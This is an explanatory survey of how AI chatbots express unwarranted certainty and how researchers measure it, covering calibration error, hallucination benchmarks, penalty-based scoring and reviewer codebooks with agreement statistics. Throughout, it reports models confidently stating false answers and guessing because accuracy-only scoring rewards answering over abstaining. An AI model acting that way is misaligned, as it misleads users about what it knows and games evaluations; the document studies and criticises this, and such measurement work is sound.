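Expressed certainty is how sure the words sound to a reader. Internal confidence is a property of the model. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model gives to possible answers or from how often the model repeats an answer when they ask the same question again. Warranted certainty is how sure a careful person would be after reading the available evidence.

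The confidence an answer expresses can differ widely from the model's internal confidence. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT first said that the meaning depends on context, but this hedge didn't indicate that the example itself might be wrong. The answers also don't show the models' internal confidence. If ChatGPT would have given a different expansion on the next try, its internal confidence was low, but its wording didn't reflect that.

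Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model's wording should match its internal confidence, a goal they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They consider this achievable because the model already contains all the necessary information. But a model can be internally confident about something false, perhaps because its training data repeated a mistake. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". A reviewer should still mark them as overconfident if the evidence did not justify the certainty. Outsiders can rarely measure internal confidence, so in practice they compare the wording with the evidence.

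### Comparing the wording with the evidence

It helps to judge the evidence before reading the answer, because fluent wording can make weak evidence seem stronger. The reviewer first notes whether the sources settle the claim, make it likely or leave it open, then looks at how the assistant worded it.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, two raters sorted answers by wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") and assertive ("definitely"). They placed plain statements such as "It opened in 1974" in the middle level. Of the wrong answers, 73.2% were in that level and only 2.1% were assertive, so a reviewer who looked only for words like "definitely" would miss nearly all the overconfidence. Because the middle level also includes "likely", some answers the study counts as unhedged may have included a mild warning.

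An answer can also be overconfident because it lacks a caveat. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes several chatbots that presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer might be true for a reader in England but wrong for one in Scotland. No single word in it is too strong, but it needs the caveat "in England". A reviewer could equally well label this error as wrong scope, so the codebook (the written rules for labelling) should specify which label to use.

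A correct answer can also be overconfident. A weather forecaster who says rain is certain when the chance is 60% is overconfident even if it rains. *Wrong with Confidence* contains many such answers. It tested five models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one that left out who or what the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of the incomplete cases and answered the rest.

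The models got 48% of their answers to the shortened questions right, and 83.6% of the right answers had no hedge. Some of these questions still contained strong clues, so not every right answer was a lucky guess. But the models mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27 of the 471 answers.

### Excessive hedging

Hedging too much is the opposite error, as when an assistant writes that the library "may possibly have opened in 1974" although the town archive gives that year. Yona and colleagues point out that if a model hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check.

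A good hedge applies only to the doubtful part of an answer. "It opened in 1974, and I think Ada Finch designed it" expresses doubt about the architect but not the date, whereas a general notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to both. Yona and colleagues recommend such specific hedges in reply to the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may take hedging for incompetence. They would also like the hedge to give the reason for the doubt, so that a user who reads "It depends which library you mean" can clarify the question, and one who reads "I found no record of the date" can look elsewhere.

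In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But a reader who ignored every hedged answer would have missed many correct ones, and two-fifths of the remaining answers would have been wrong.

### How readers interpret an assistant's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants could not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated separately.

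People who read the models' ordinary explanations of the multiple-choice answers overestimated how often the models were right. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of it. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on this measure, which is called the area under the curve (AUC).

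In a second set of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and also varied the length of the explanations. People trusted the answers less when the wording was less certain. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong. An answer can therefore sound more certain because it is detailed, which a reviewer who looks only at hedges will miss.

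Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant with well-matched wording by keeping only the estimates from cases where the stated certainty fitted the model's internal confidence. These estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, people's own choices on the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to work out a better answer when warned that the model's was doubtful.

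The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. People who read answers from a more accurate assistant might overestimate its accuracy less. The effect of hedges is more likely to hold for other models, since it appeared with all three tested.

Training models on human ratings may encourage overconfidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on their ratings can then score higher by sounding sure than by being accurate.

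### Asking the same question again

A reviewer who can't see a model's internal confidence can still look for overconfidence by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The chatbot also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

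A reviewer who didn't know Kalai's birthday could still have spotted a problem, because the assistant's answers contradicted each other. Two contradictory answers can't both be true, so the same evidence can't justify certainty about both. If the assistant states both with certainty, at least one is overconfident, unless the facts or the evidence changed between the two answers. An assistant that named one prime minister on Sunday and another on Monday might have been right both times. Reviewers should therefore record the date of each answer and, where possible, the pages it relied on.

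Agreement between answers proves much less. A model that has learned a false date may repeat it every day with complete consistency.

Full Fact's benchmark uses repetition on a larger scale. Over ten weeks in 2026, its fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading AI models every day. For the first report they assessed repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

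- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot conveys uncertainty, cites good sources, admits its limits and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of the question.
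- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important subjects are balanced, avoid amplifying misinformation and help people take part.

This scheme has no separate criterion for overconfidence. Overconfidence can count against transparency if the chatbot does not state its uncertainty, or against timeliness if it presents an old figure as current. A newsroom that wanted to track overconfidence would need to add a label for it.

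The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. But besides ignoring differences within the UK, they sometimes missed a change in a policy or figure, which could mislead people about their rights or benefits. They also credited sources inconsistently. Full Fact found a handful of other clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

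The benchmark repeats its questions daily, so it is good at detecting answers that change, but 22 questions are too few to show how often chatbots are wrong in general. Error counts also depend heavily on which questions are asked. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in which models made dozens of major errors, but that trial asked them to assess false claims.

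A model's answers can vary even when the question is easy. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in December 2026, measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. One correct answer, even to a simple arithmetic question, is therefore weak evidence that a model will be right the next time.

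Reviewers can also look for overconfidence by comparing models' answers. For Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a fact-checking platform asked five leading models to rate 1,000 claims from its users on a five-point scale from true to false. The models disagreed on 63% of the claims, yet rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of answers. Neighbouring verdicts on the scale may both be defensible, but if one model confidently calls a claim true and another confidently calls it false, at least one of them is overconfident.

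### Calibration error

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a model says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

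$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. $\text{conf}_m$ is the group's average confidence and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of its answers that are correct.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence:

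| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 points too confident |
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points too cautious |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.16$, or 16 percentage points. Comparing only the overall averages, 81% confidence and 73% accuracy, would give a gap of 8 points, because the underconfidence in one group cancels part of the overconfidence in the other. ECE avoids this, but it doesn't show the direction of the errors. An assistant that was always underconfident could also score 0.16, so publishing each group's confidence and accuracy along with the total is useful.

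A low calibration error doesn't mean that confidence is useful for finding mistakes. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUC measures this ability, which is called discrimination. The assistant in the table has an AUC of only about 0.53, with ties counted as half, because it is right almost as often at 60% confidence as at 95%. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the three levels of wording had an AUC of 0.56.

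To calculate ECE, a tester needs a numerical confidence for each answer. Steyvers and colleagues used the models' internal probabilities, but many commercial products don't provide them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) instead asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after answering. Their 3,000 questions concern invented people and things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, and documents with the answer blacked out. They sorted the responses into abstentions, hedged answers, unhedged correct answers and unhedged wrong answers, and calculated calibration only for the unhedged answers.

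In August 2026, Claude 5 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of the 14 models in the main analysis, at 0.14, and Gemma 4 31B the highest, at 0.74. These figures would be a poor guide to everyday use, because half the questions had no answer that a model could have known, so any unhedged answer to them was wrong. Comparing caution with calibration is more informative, and shows that a model that often declines to answer may still be badly overconfident when it does answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of the questions, but its calibration error when it answered plainly was 0.42. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on only 28% and had a slightly lower error, 0.37.

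The study also shows that confidence figures can mislead when a model declines to answer. Şenol and colleagues told the models to report 0 if they had given no factual answer, but the median model did so for only 35.6% of its abstentions. Some models reported 95% or more, perhaps because they were sure that declining was the right decision. If so, including those figures in a measure of overconfidence would mean comparing a model's confidence in its decision to decline with the accuracy of its factual answers.

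### AA-Omniscience's two measures

Testers can measure overconfidence without confidence figures by counting how often a model answers when it should have abstained. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does this with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have to answer from memory, without searching, and are told to answer only if they are confident.

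A grading model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million British thermal units per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8; "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are:

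$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. "Hallucination" here means any wrong answer, however tentative its wording.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test. It got 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong (79 − 12 = 67). The remaining 9% were partial answers or abstentions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which here is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere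 from about 51% to 63%.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Their net scores can't be above 64, because three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 take the top places with 67, 65 and 64, so neither Gemini model got more than about 66% of the questions right. But they gave at most four or five wrong answers per 100 questions, while Fable gave about 12.

The measures rank models differently because the hallucination rate ignores every question that a model gets right. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 12 wrong and answers 9 partially or not at all. If it learned the answers to 5 of those 9 and still got the same 12 wrong, its net score would rise from 67 to 72, and users would have good reason to prefer it. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 75%, because the 12 errors would be out of 16 responses that weren't fully correct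 instead of 21.

Conversely, a model that knows little can have a low hallucination rate and still give more wrong answers than right ones. When the first version launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly. Its net score was therefore about −6, while Grok 4's was slightly above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the net score is also flawed, because a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

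Claude Fable 5.2 gave about 79 right answers for every 12 wrong ones, so its hallucination rate of 57% does not mean that more than half of its answers were wrong. Its net score is also a large improvement on the best from the first version of the benchmark, 4.8, which Claude 4.1 Opus achieved. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it produced v1.1, which lowered most models' scores, so a simple comparison probably understates the progress.

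Neither measure accounts for wording, so a wrong answer that begins with "I think" counts the same as one that begins with "definitely". Şenol and colleagues would count the hedged answer as a form of restraint. AA-Omniscience therefore measures whether a model abstains when it should, which is related to avoiding overconfident wording but is a separate skill. The models also can't search, so the results don't show how an assistant behaves when it has a web page to read.

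### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did the work at OpenAI, offer an explanation for why models guess. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, after an earlier version in 2025. It begins with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Country capitals appear often in the training data, but a private person's birthday may appear only once and follows no pattern. The researchers prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the rate of false answers after this stage will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

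Later stages of training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer comparing the two on accuracy alone would choose o4-mini.

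The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected score from answering is:

$$q - (1-q)L$$

Answering is worthwhile only if this is greater than 0, the score for abstaining. Rearranging gives:

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A tester who wants models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds some threshold $t$ can therefore set the penalty at:

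$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Substituting this into the condition gives $q > t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A model that is right exactly 75% of the time would gain 1 point on three of every four answers and lose 3 points on the other, for an average of zero. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. The AA-Omniscience net score has a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

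The choice of penalty can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and 12% wrong. An imaginary, more cautious model might get 60% right with a hallucination rate of 4%, which means 1.6% wrong. With a penalty of 1, Fable scores 67 and the cautious model scores 58.4. With a penalty of 3, Fable scores 43 and the cautious model scores 55.2. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 1.8, which corresponds to a threshold of about 65%. This assumes that both models would give the same answers under either penalty, although a good model would abstain more often if it were told that the penalty was higher.

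For that reason, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. Using SimpleQA, they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a simple method for reducing errors: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. With open rubrics, the method improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty was zero, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

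The models were also overconfident in the experiment. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the extra check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Objections to the scoring argument

Users don't state a penalty for errors when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm from an error depends on the situation, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Open rubrics show whether a model can adjust to a stated penalty, but not whether it can judge the likely harm from an ordinary question about a lift. A model might also learn to be careful only when the prompt includes a scoring rule.

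A more fundamental objection is that better incentives can't help a model whose confidence doesn't separate its wrong answers from its right ones. Yona and colleagues simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, the top of the usual range for factual questions in the studies they review, it would have to withhold about 28%. Penalties would make such a model more cautious, but many developers may not accept losing that many correct answers. Other researchers believe that models contain better signals of truth that current methods fail to extract. If so, models could reduce their errors while withholding fewer correct answers.

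Yona and colleagues, who like Kim and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, would rather have the model give doubtful answers with suitable hedges than abstain. This keeps useful information but depends on readers noticing the hedge and acting on it. The results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers do notice, but that a long explanation after the hedge could restore some of the lost trust.

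Models are also influenced by the people who rate their answers during training. If these raters prefer confident answers, changing the benchmarks will not remove that preference. Rewarding hedges directly might teach a model a crude rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Testers can check for this by asking each question several times. If the hedges reflect the model's actual uncertainty, the hedged answers should change more often than the unhedged ones.

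## How reviewers assign labels and how far they agree

When an error fits two labels, such as "wrong scope" and "overconfident wording", the codebook has to specify which one to use. Otherwise a newsroom's totals for both errors will depend on which reviewer read which answers. Clear rules matter even more when reviewers work in different offices, as they did at the 22 broadcasters in the EBU study.

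### Making a codebook

Reviewers usually build a codebook by reading a sample of faulty answers and describing each fault in their own words, a step called open coding. They then group similar descriptions and define each group.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) used this method to classify errors in answers about scientific papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and put them to an assistant built on Mixtral, an older open model. They commented on each answer, and then they and a model developer summed up each line of the comments in a short note. This produced 49 different notes, of which 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. For example, one answer about testing a microphone array left out the main early test. The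 developer noted missing information, while the scientist also saw that the order of events was wrong.

In three two-hour meetings, the whole team sorted the notes into seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting faults and system failures. They dropped the note "misleading" because it describes the effect of an error. A wrong number and a missing detail can both mislead a reader, but they need different fixes.

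Language models can also write the first notes, as they did for *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* The OPPO team kept a running list of codes to compare new cases with.

A name and a definition are rarely enough to settle difficult cases. The researchers behind *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of language models that repair faulty programs, also recorded the evidence each label required and some borderline examples. An entry for "wrong scope" might look like this:

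| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | The claim is true, but of a different place, period or group from the one stated or implied. |
| Evidence required | A source that gives the correct scope. |
| Example | "Seven cases in the UK and Europe", when the figure is for the UK alone. |
| Not this label | A claim with the right scope but too much certainty. Use "overconfident wording". |
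| Borderline case | England's rules, with no mention of the other nations. Use this label if the rules differ elsewhere and the user did not ask about England. |

Two people label the same answers separately and compare the results. If one keeps choosing "wrong scope" where the other chooses "overconfident wording", the two definitions probably overlap. The reviewers revise the definitions and try again on new answers, since they may remember their labels for the old ones.

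### The order of decisions for one sentence

After splitting a suspect sentence into claims, a reviewer can ask these questions about each claim:

1. Is it factual? If it is an opinion, check only whether the answer presents it as fact.
2. Does the evidence support it? Record "supported", "contradicted" or "no evidence found", and where you looked.
3. If it is unsupported, what is the nearest true statement? The difference gives the subtype, such as a wrong date.
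4. Does the cited page back it? Ask this even if the claim is true.
5. Did the search find the right page, and did the model use it correctly? If you have no logs and can't tell, write "unknown".
6. Does the wording fit the evidence the assistant had?
7. How much harm could the error do?

The reviewer then checks the whole answer for omissions, which don't belong to any one sentence.

One claim can fail several of these checks. Martin-Boyle and colleagues applied every label that fitted, so an answer could be both incorrect and incomplete. To avoid counting one faulty claim several times, the reviewer can also choose the most serious label as the claim's main label. If two are equally serious, the reviewer chooses the one that comes first in the order above. If a later sentence repeats an earlier mistake, the reviewer labels both and notes the repetition.

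Some codebooks combine support and wording in one label. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) classifies a false claim stated as fact as a hallucination, but a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as only an "error". A wrong answer such as "I think it opened in 1947" would therefore not count as a hallucination. If reviewers record support and wording separately, they can count both hallucinations and all wrong answers.

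### A rule for severity

The codebook has to define severity, because a misspelt name should not count as much as a wrong dose. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests AI agents on 120 legal tasks, such as writing a memo from a set of case documents, and has a strict severity rule. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and "minor" if it is a real error but unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. One material hallucination removes all credit for the task, while minor ones do not affect the score.

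According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the check covers statements that contradict the case documents, attribute something to them that they don't contain, or make a specific claim about the case with no basis in them. It does not cover mistakes about statutes or earlier court decisions, so a document with such mistakes can still pass.

A document must also pass every item on a checklist, and the median checklist has 55 items. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), Harvey, the legal AI company that created the original benchmark, argues that a memo catching eight of ten material risks is not 80% useful, because the two it misses could ruin the deal.

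In early December 2026, the leading system, Astra for Law 6.2, passed 94.4% of checklist items but scored 20.8%. It averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so it can have lost credit under the hallucination rule on at most about 3% of tasks. Nearly all the other credit it lost was for missed checklist items. Muse Spark 1.3 passed more items (96.0%) but scored 8.9%, with an average of 1.68 material hallucinations per task.

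An all-or-nothing score makes sense when someone has to decide whether a document can go to a client. It is less useful to a developer, because a document with one material error gets the same zero as a document with five. Reviewers should therefore record the severity of each error before applying any all-or-nothing score.

### Labelling a four-sentence answer

Suppose a user asks who designed the invented town library and whether it is possible to borrow records there on a Monday. The search finds the town archive, a newspaper report, a council newsletter and the page of opening hours, and the logs show that the full text of all four reached the model. The assistant writes four sentences:

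| Sentence | Page cited | What the page contains | Labels, main one first | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada Finch designed the library." | Town archive | No architect. The newspaper report names her. | Citation error | Minor |
| "It has lent records since 1976." | Town archive | The same year | None | None |
| "The record collection will move upstairs in May." | Council newsletter | The collection "will probably" move upstairs in May. | Overconfident wording | Minor |
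| "The library is open on Mondays." | Opening hours | The library closes on Mondays. | Contradicted claim, retrieval error, citation error, overconfident wording | Material |

The first sentence is true, and the search found the page that proves it, so only the link needs to change. The third sentence has the right content and source but leaves out "probably".

The last sentence gets four labels, all because the model misread one page. The claim is false, the model failed to use the page correctly, the link does not support the sentence, and the wording is far too certain for a claim that the page contradicts. A table of all labels would show six errors in the answer, while a table of main labels would show three faulty claims. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which one a report uses.

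The last error is material because it could cause the user to make a wasted trip. If the user had asked only about the architect, a reviewer might reasonably call it minor. The answer covers both parts of the question, so it has no omissions. The answer would get no credit under a rule like the one in the legal benchmark.

### Cohen's kappa

To find out whether two reviewers apply a codebook in the same way, a team can compare their labels. Suppose they each judge the same 100 claims:

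| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| First reviewer rejects | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 82 claims, so their raw agreement is 82%. But both pass most claims, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

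Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The first reviewer passes 78% of claims and the second 80%, so by chance both would pass $0.78 \times 0.80 = 62.4\%$ and both would reject $0.22 \times 0.20 = 4.4\%$. Together that makes 66.8%, which gives:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.668}{1 - 0.668} \approx 0.46$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many textbooks require 0.80. By either standard, 0.46 is poor. It is this low because both reviewers rejected only 12 of the 30 claims in the table that at least one of them rejected.

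Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the reviewers had both passed 41 claims, both rejected 41 and disagreed on the other 18, with each passing nine that the other rejected, their raw agreement would still be 82%, but kappa would be 0.64. Kappa can be very low when an error is rare. Suppose each reviewer finds three invented quotations among 100 claims, with no overlap between the two sets. They agree on 94% of the claims, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a low kappa with high raw agreement may reflect an imbalance between labels and is not necessarily a sign of careless work. It is best to publish the full table so that readers can judge.

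The basic kappa formula handles only two reviewers and weights all disagreements equally, so one between "minor" and "material" counts the same as one between "no error" and "material". The team should calculate kappa before the reviewers discuss their differences, because afterwards they usually agree on everything.

Reviewers' agreement matters when measuring an error rate, because the rate should not depend on who did the labelling. Agreement is not a goal in every kind of research. Reflexive thematic analysis, for example, relies on the researcher's own interpretation, so a second person need not reach the same result.

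### Which labels divide reviewers

Several studies have measured how far people agree when they label errors in AI output. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators compared answers from 17 models with verified answers. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) covers Arabic answers in four subject areas, and *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) covers invented figures in financial text. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), trained annotators looked for errors in edited texts in four languages without seeing which error, if any, each edit was meant to introduce. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues had a second person label 300 short answers as sound or false.

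| Study | What people labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Hallucination or not, with verified answers to compare | 0.94–0.98 |
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Error or no error | 0.92 |
| | Broad type of error | 0.86 |
| | Fine type of error | 0.80 |
| *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* | Sums of money | 0.88 |
| | Other figures | 0.66 |
| | Implied claims | 0.45 |
| *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* | Errors in the repair | 0.82 |
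| | Errors of understanding | 0.49 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Sound or false answer | 0.81 |
| *Halluverse-M^3* | Presence and type of error, in English | 0.83 |
| | The same, in Hindi | 0.74 |

Comparing agreement within a study is safer than comparing it between studies, where the tasks and the frequency of errors differ. Comparisons within one study suggest that people agree most when they can check a definite statement against a definite answer. In the financial study, annotators rarely disagreed about sums of money. They disagreed far more about implied claims, often because a model had paraphrased a vague phrase such as "remained stable" and they were unsure whether the source supported the paraphrase.

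Finer categories also produce more disagreement. In *HalluScope* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, three people checked the marked errors in 100 samples. They usually agreed on whether a stretch of text was wrong but sometimes disagreed about the type of error. If two fine labels are still hard to separate after several revisions, the team should publish only the broader category.

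Discussion can settle the remaining cases. For *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, the two annotators met two more experienced researchers face to face and assigned a final label only once the annotators agreed. This produces a usable set of labels, but the first-round kappa of 0.49 better indicates how closely another pair would agree using the same codebook.

High agreement does not prove that the labels are right. If two reviewers both accept an invented reference, their agreement raises kappa even though both are wrong. Huang and Lane's analysis of SHAM-Bench suggests that even published labels can contain many mistakes.

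### What ten experts missed

Martin-Boyle and colleagues found such a shared blind spot when they tested their schema with ten more scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each participant chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. In a two-hour session, participants first read the assistant's answers and said aloud what was wrong. They then checked the answers again using more than 30 questions based on the schema, such as whether all the information in a citation was correct.

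| Error | Experts who found it without the list | Experts who found it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing details | 8 | 1 |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 |
| Too many words | 8 | 0 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Wholly or partly invented citations | 1 | 8 |

The second column seems to count only new finds, which would explain the zeros. Without help, all ten experts noticed when the assistant had misunderstood their work, but only one reported an invented citation. Several others found one only when prompted by the list. The paper's table gives their number as eight, but its text names five. Expertise in a subject did not lead people to check the references. The researchers suggest that the experts may not have known that models invent citations, and that checking them took too long in a timed session.

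The list probably revealed the citation errors rather than suggested them, because a wrong author or page number is wrong whether or not someone asks about it. It is more plausible that the list influenced judgements of taste. People who read "Is the answer clear and concise?" may start to find answers wordy that had not bothered them before, and the experts did differ on such matters: some wanted full technical detail, while others criticised the same amount of detail as verbose. But the list produced few new complaints of that kind, perhaps because most experts had already made them.

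The study can't fully separate the effect of the list from the effect of a second reading, because every expert worked first without the list and then with it, and no comparison group reread the answers without it. A fairer test would give the list to only half the reviewers and include answers already known to be sound. If the list only helps reviewers notice real errors, those who have it should find more faults in the bad answers but no more in the sound ones. If they also flag more of the sound answers, as the model graders in Farrow and colleagues' study did to some extent, the list is leading them to report errors that aren't there.

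A list of error types can also narrow what reviewers look for. Before seeing the list, some of the experts reported invented equations, false technical descriptions and errors about the wider field. The first version of the schema included none of these, so the researchers added all three. The experts might not have mentioned them if they had started with the list, so it seems wise to let reviewers comment freely before they use it.

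The experts also found the list tiring, which is a good reason to leave some checks to software. A program can look up a reference in a library catalogue but is less able to judge whether an answer missed the main point of a paper. The results come from ten people in science and engineering and one old model, so they are weak evidence of how often current assistants make these errors and better evidence of what careful readers overlook.

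### Language models as graders

Expert time is expensive, so many teams have a language model assign the labels. A typical prompt contains the question, the answer, evidence and the definition of an error. In *HIVE*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) gave a small model each question, all the accepted answers and the answer to be graded. The model had to return a verdict, its confidence, a type of error, the shortest suspect passage copied word for word, and a brief reason. A person can quickly check the copied passage and the reason.

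Fixed rules then compared the answer with the accepted ones and could overturn the grading model's verdict, for instance if a question required two names and the answer gave only one. The program also marked an answer as incorrect if the grader's output was in the wrong format. This is cautious, but it counts a fault in the grader as an error by the assistant. Rerunning such cases or reporting them separately would make the counts more accurate.

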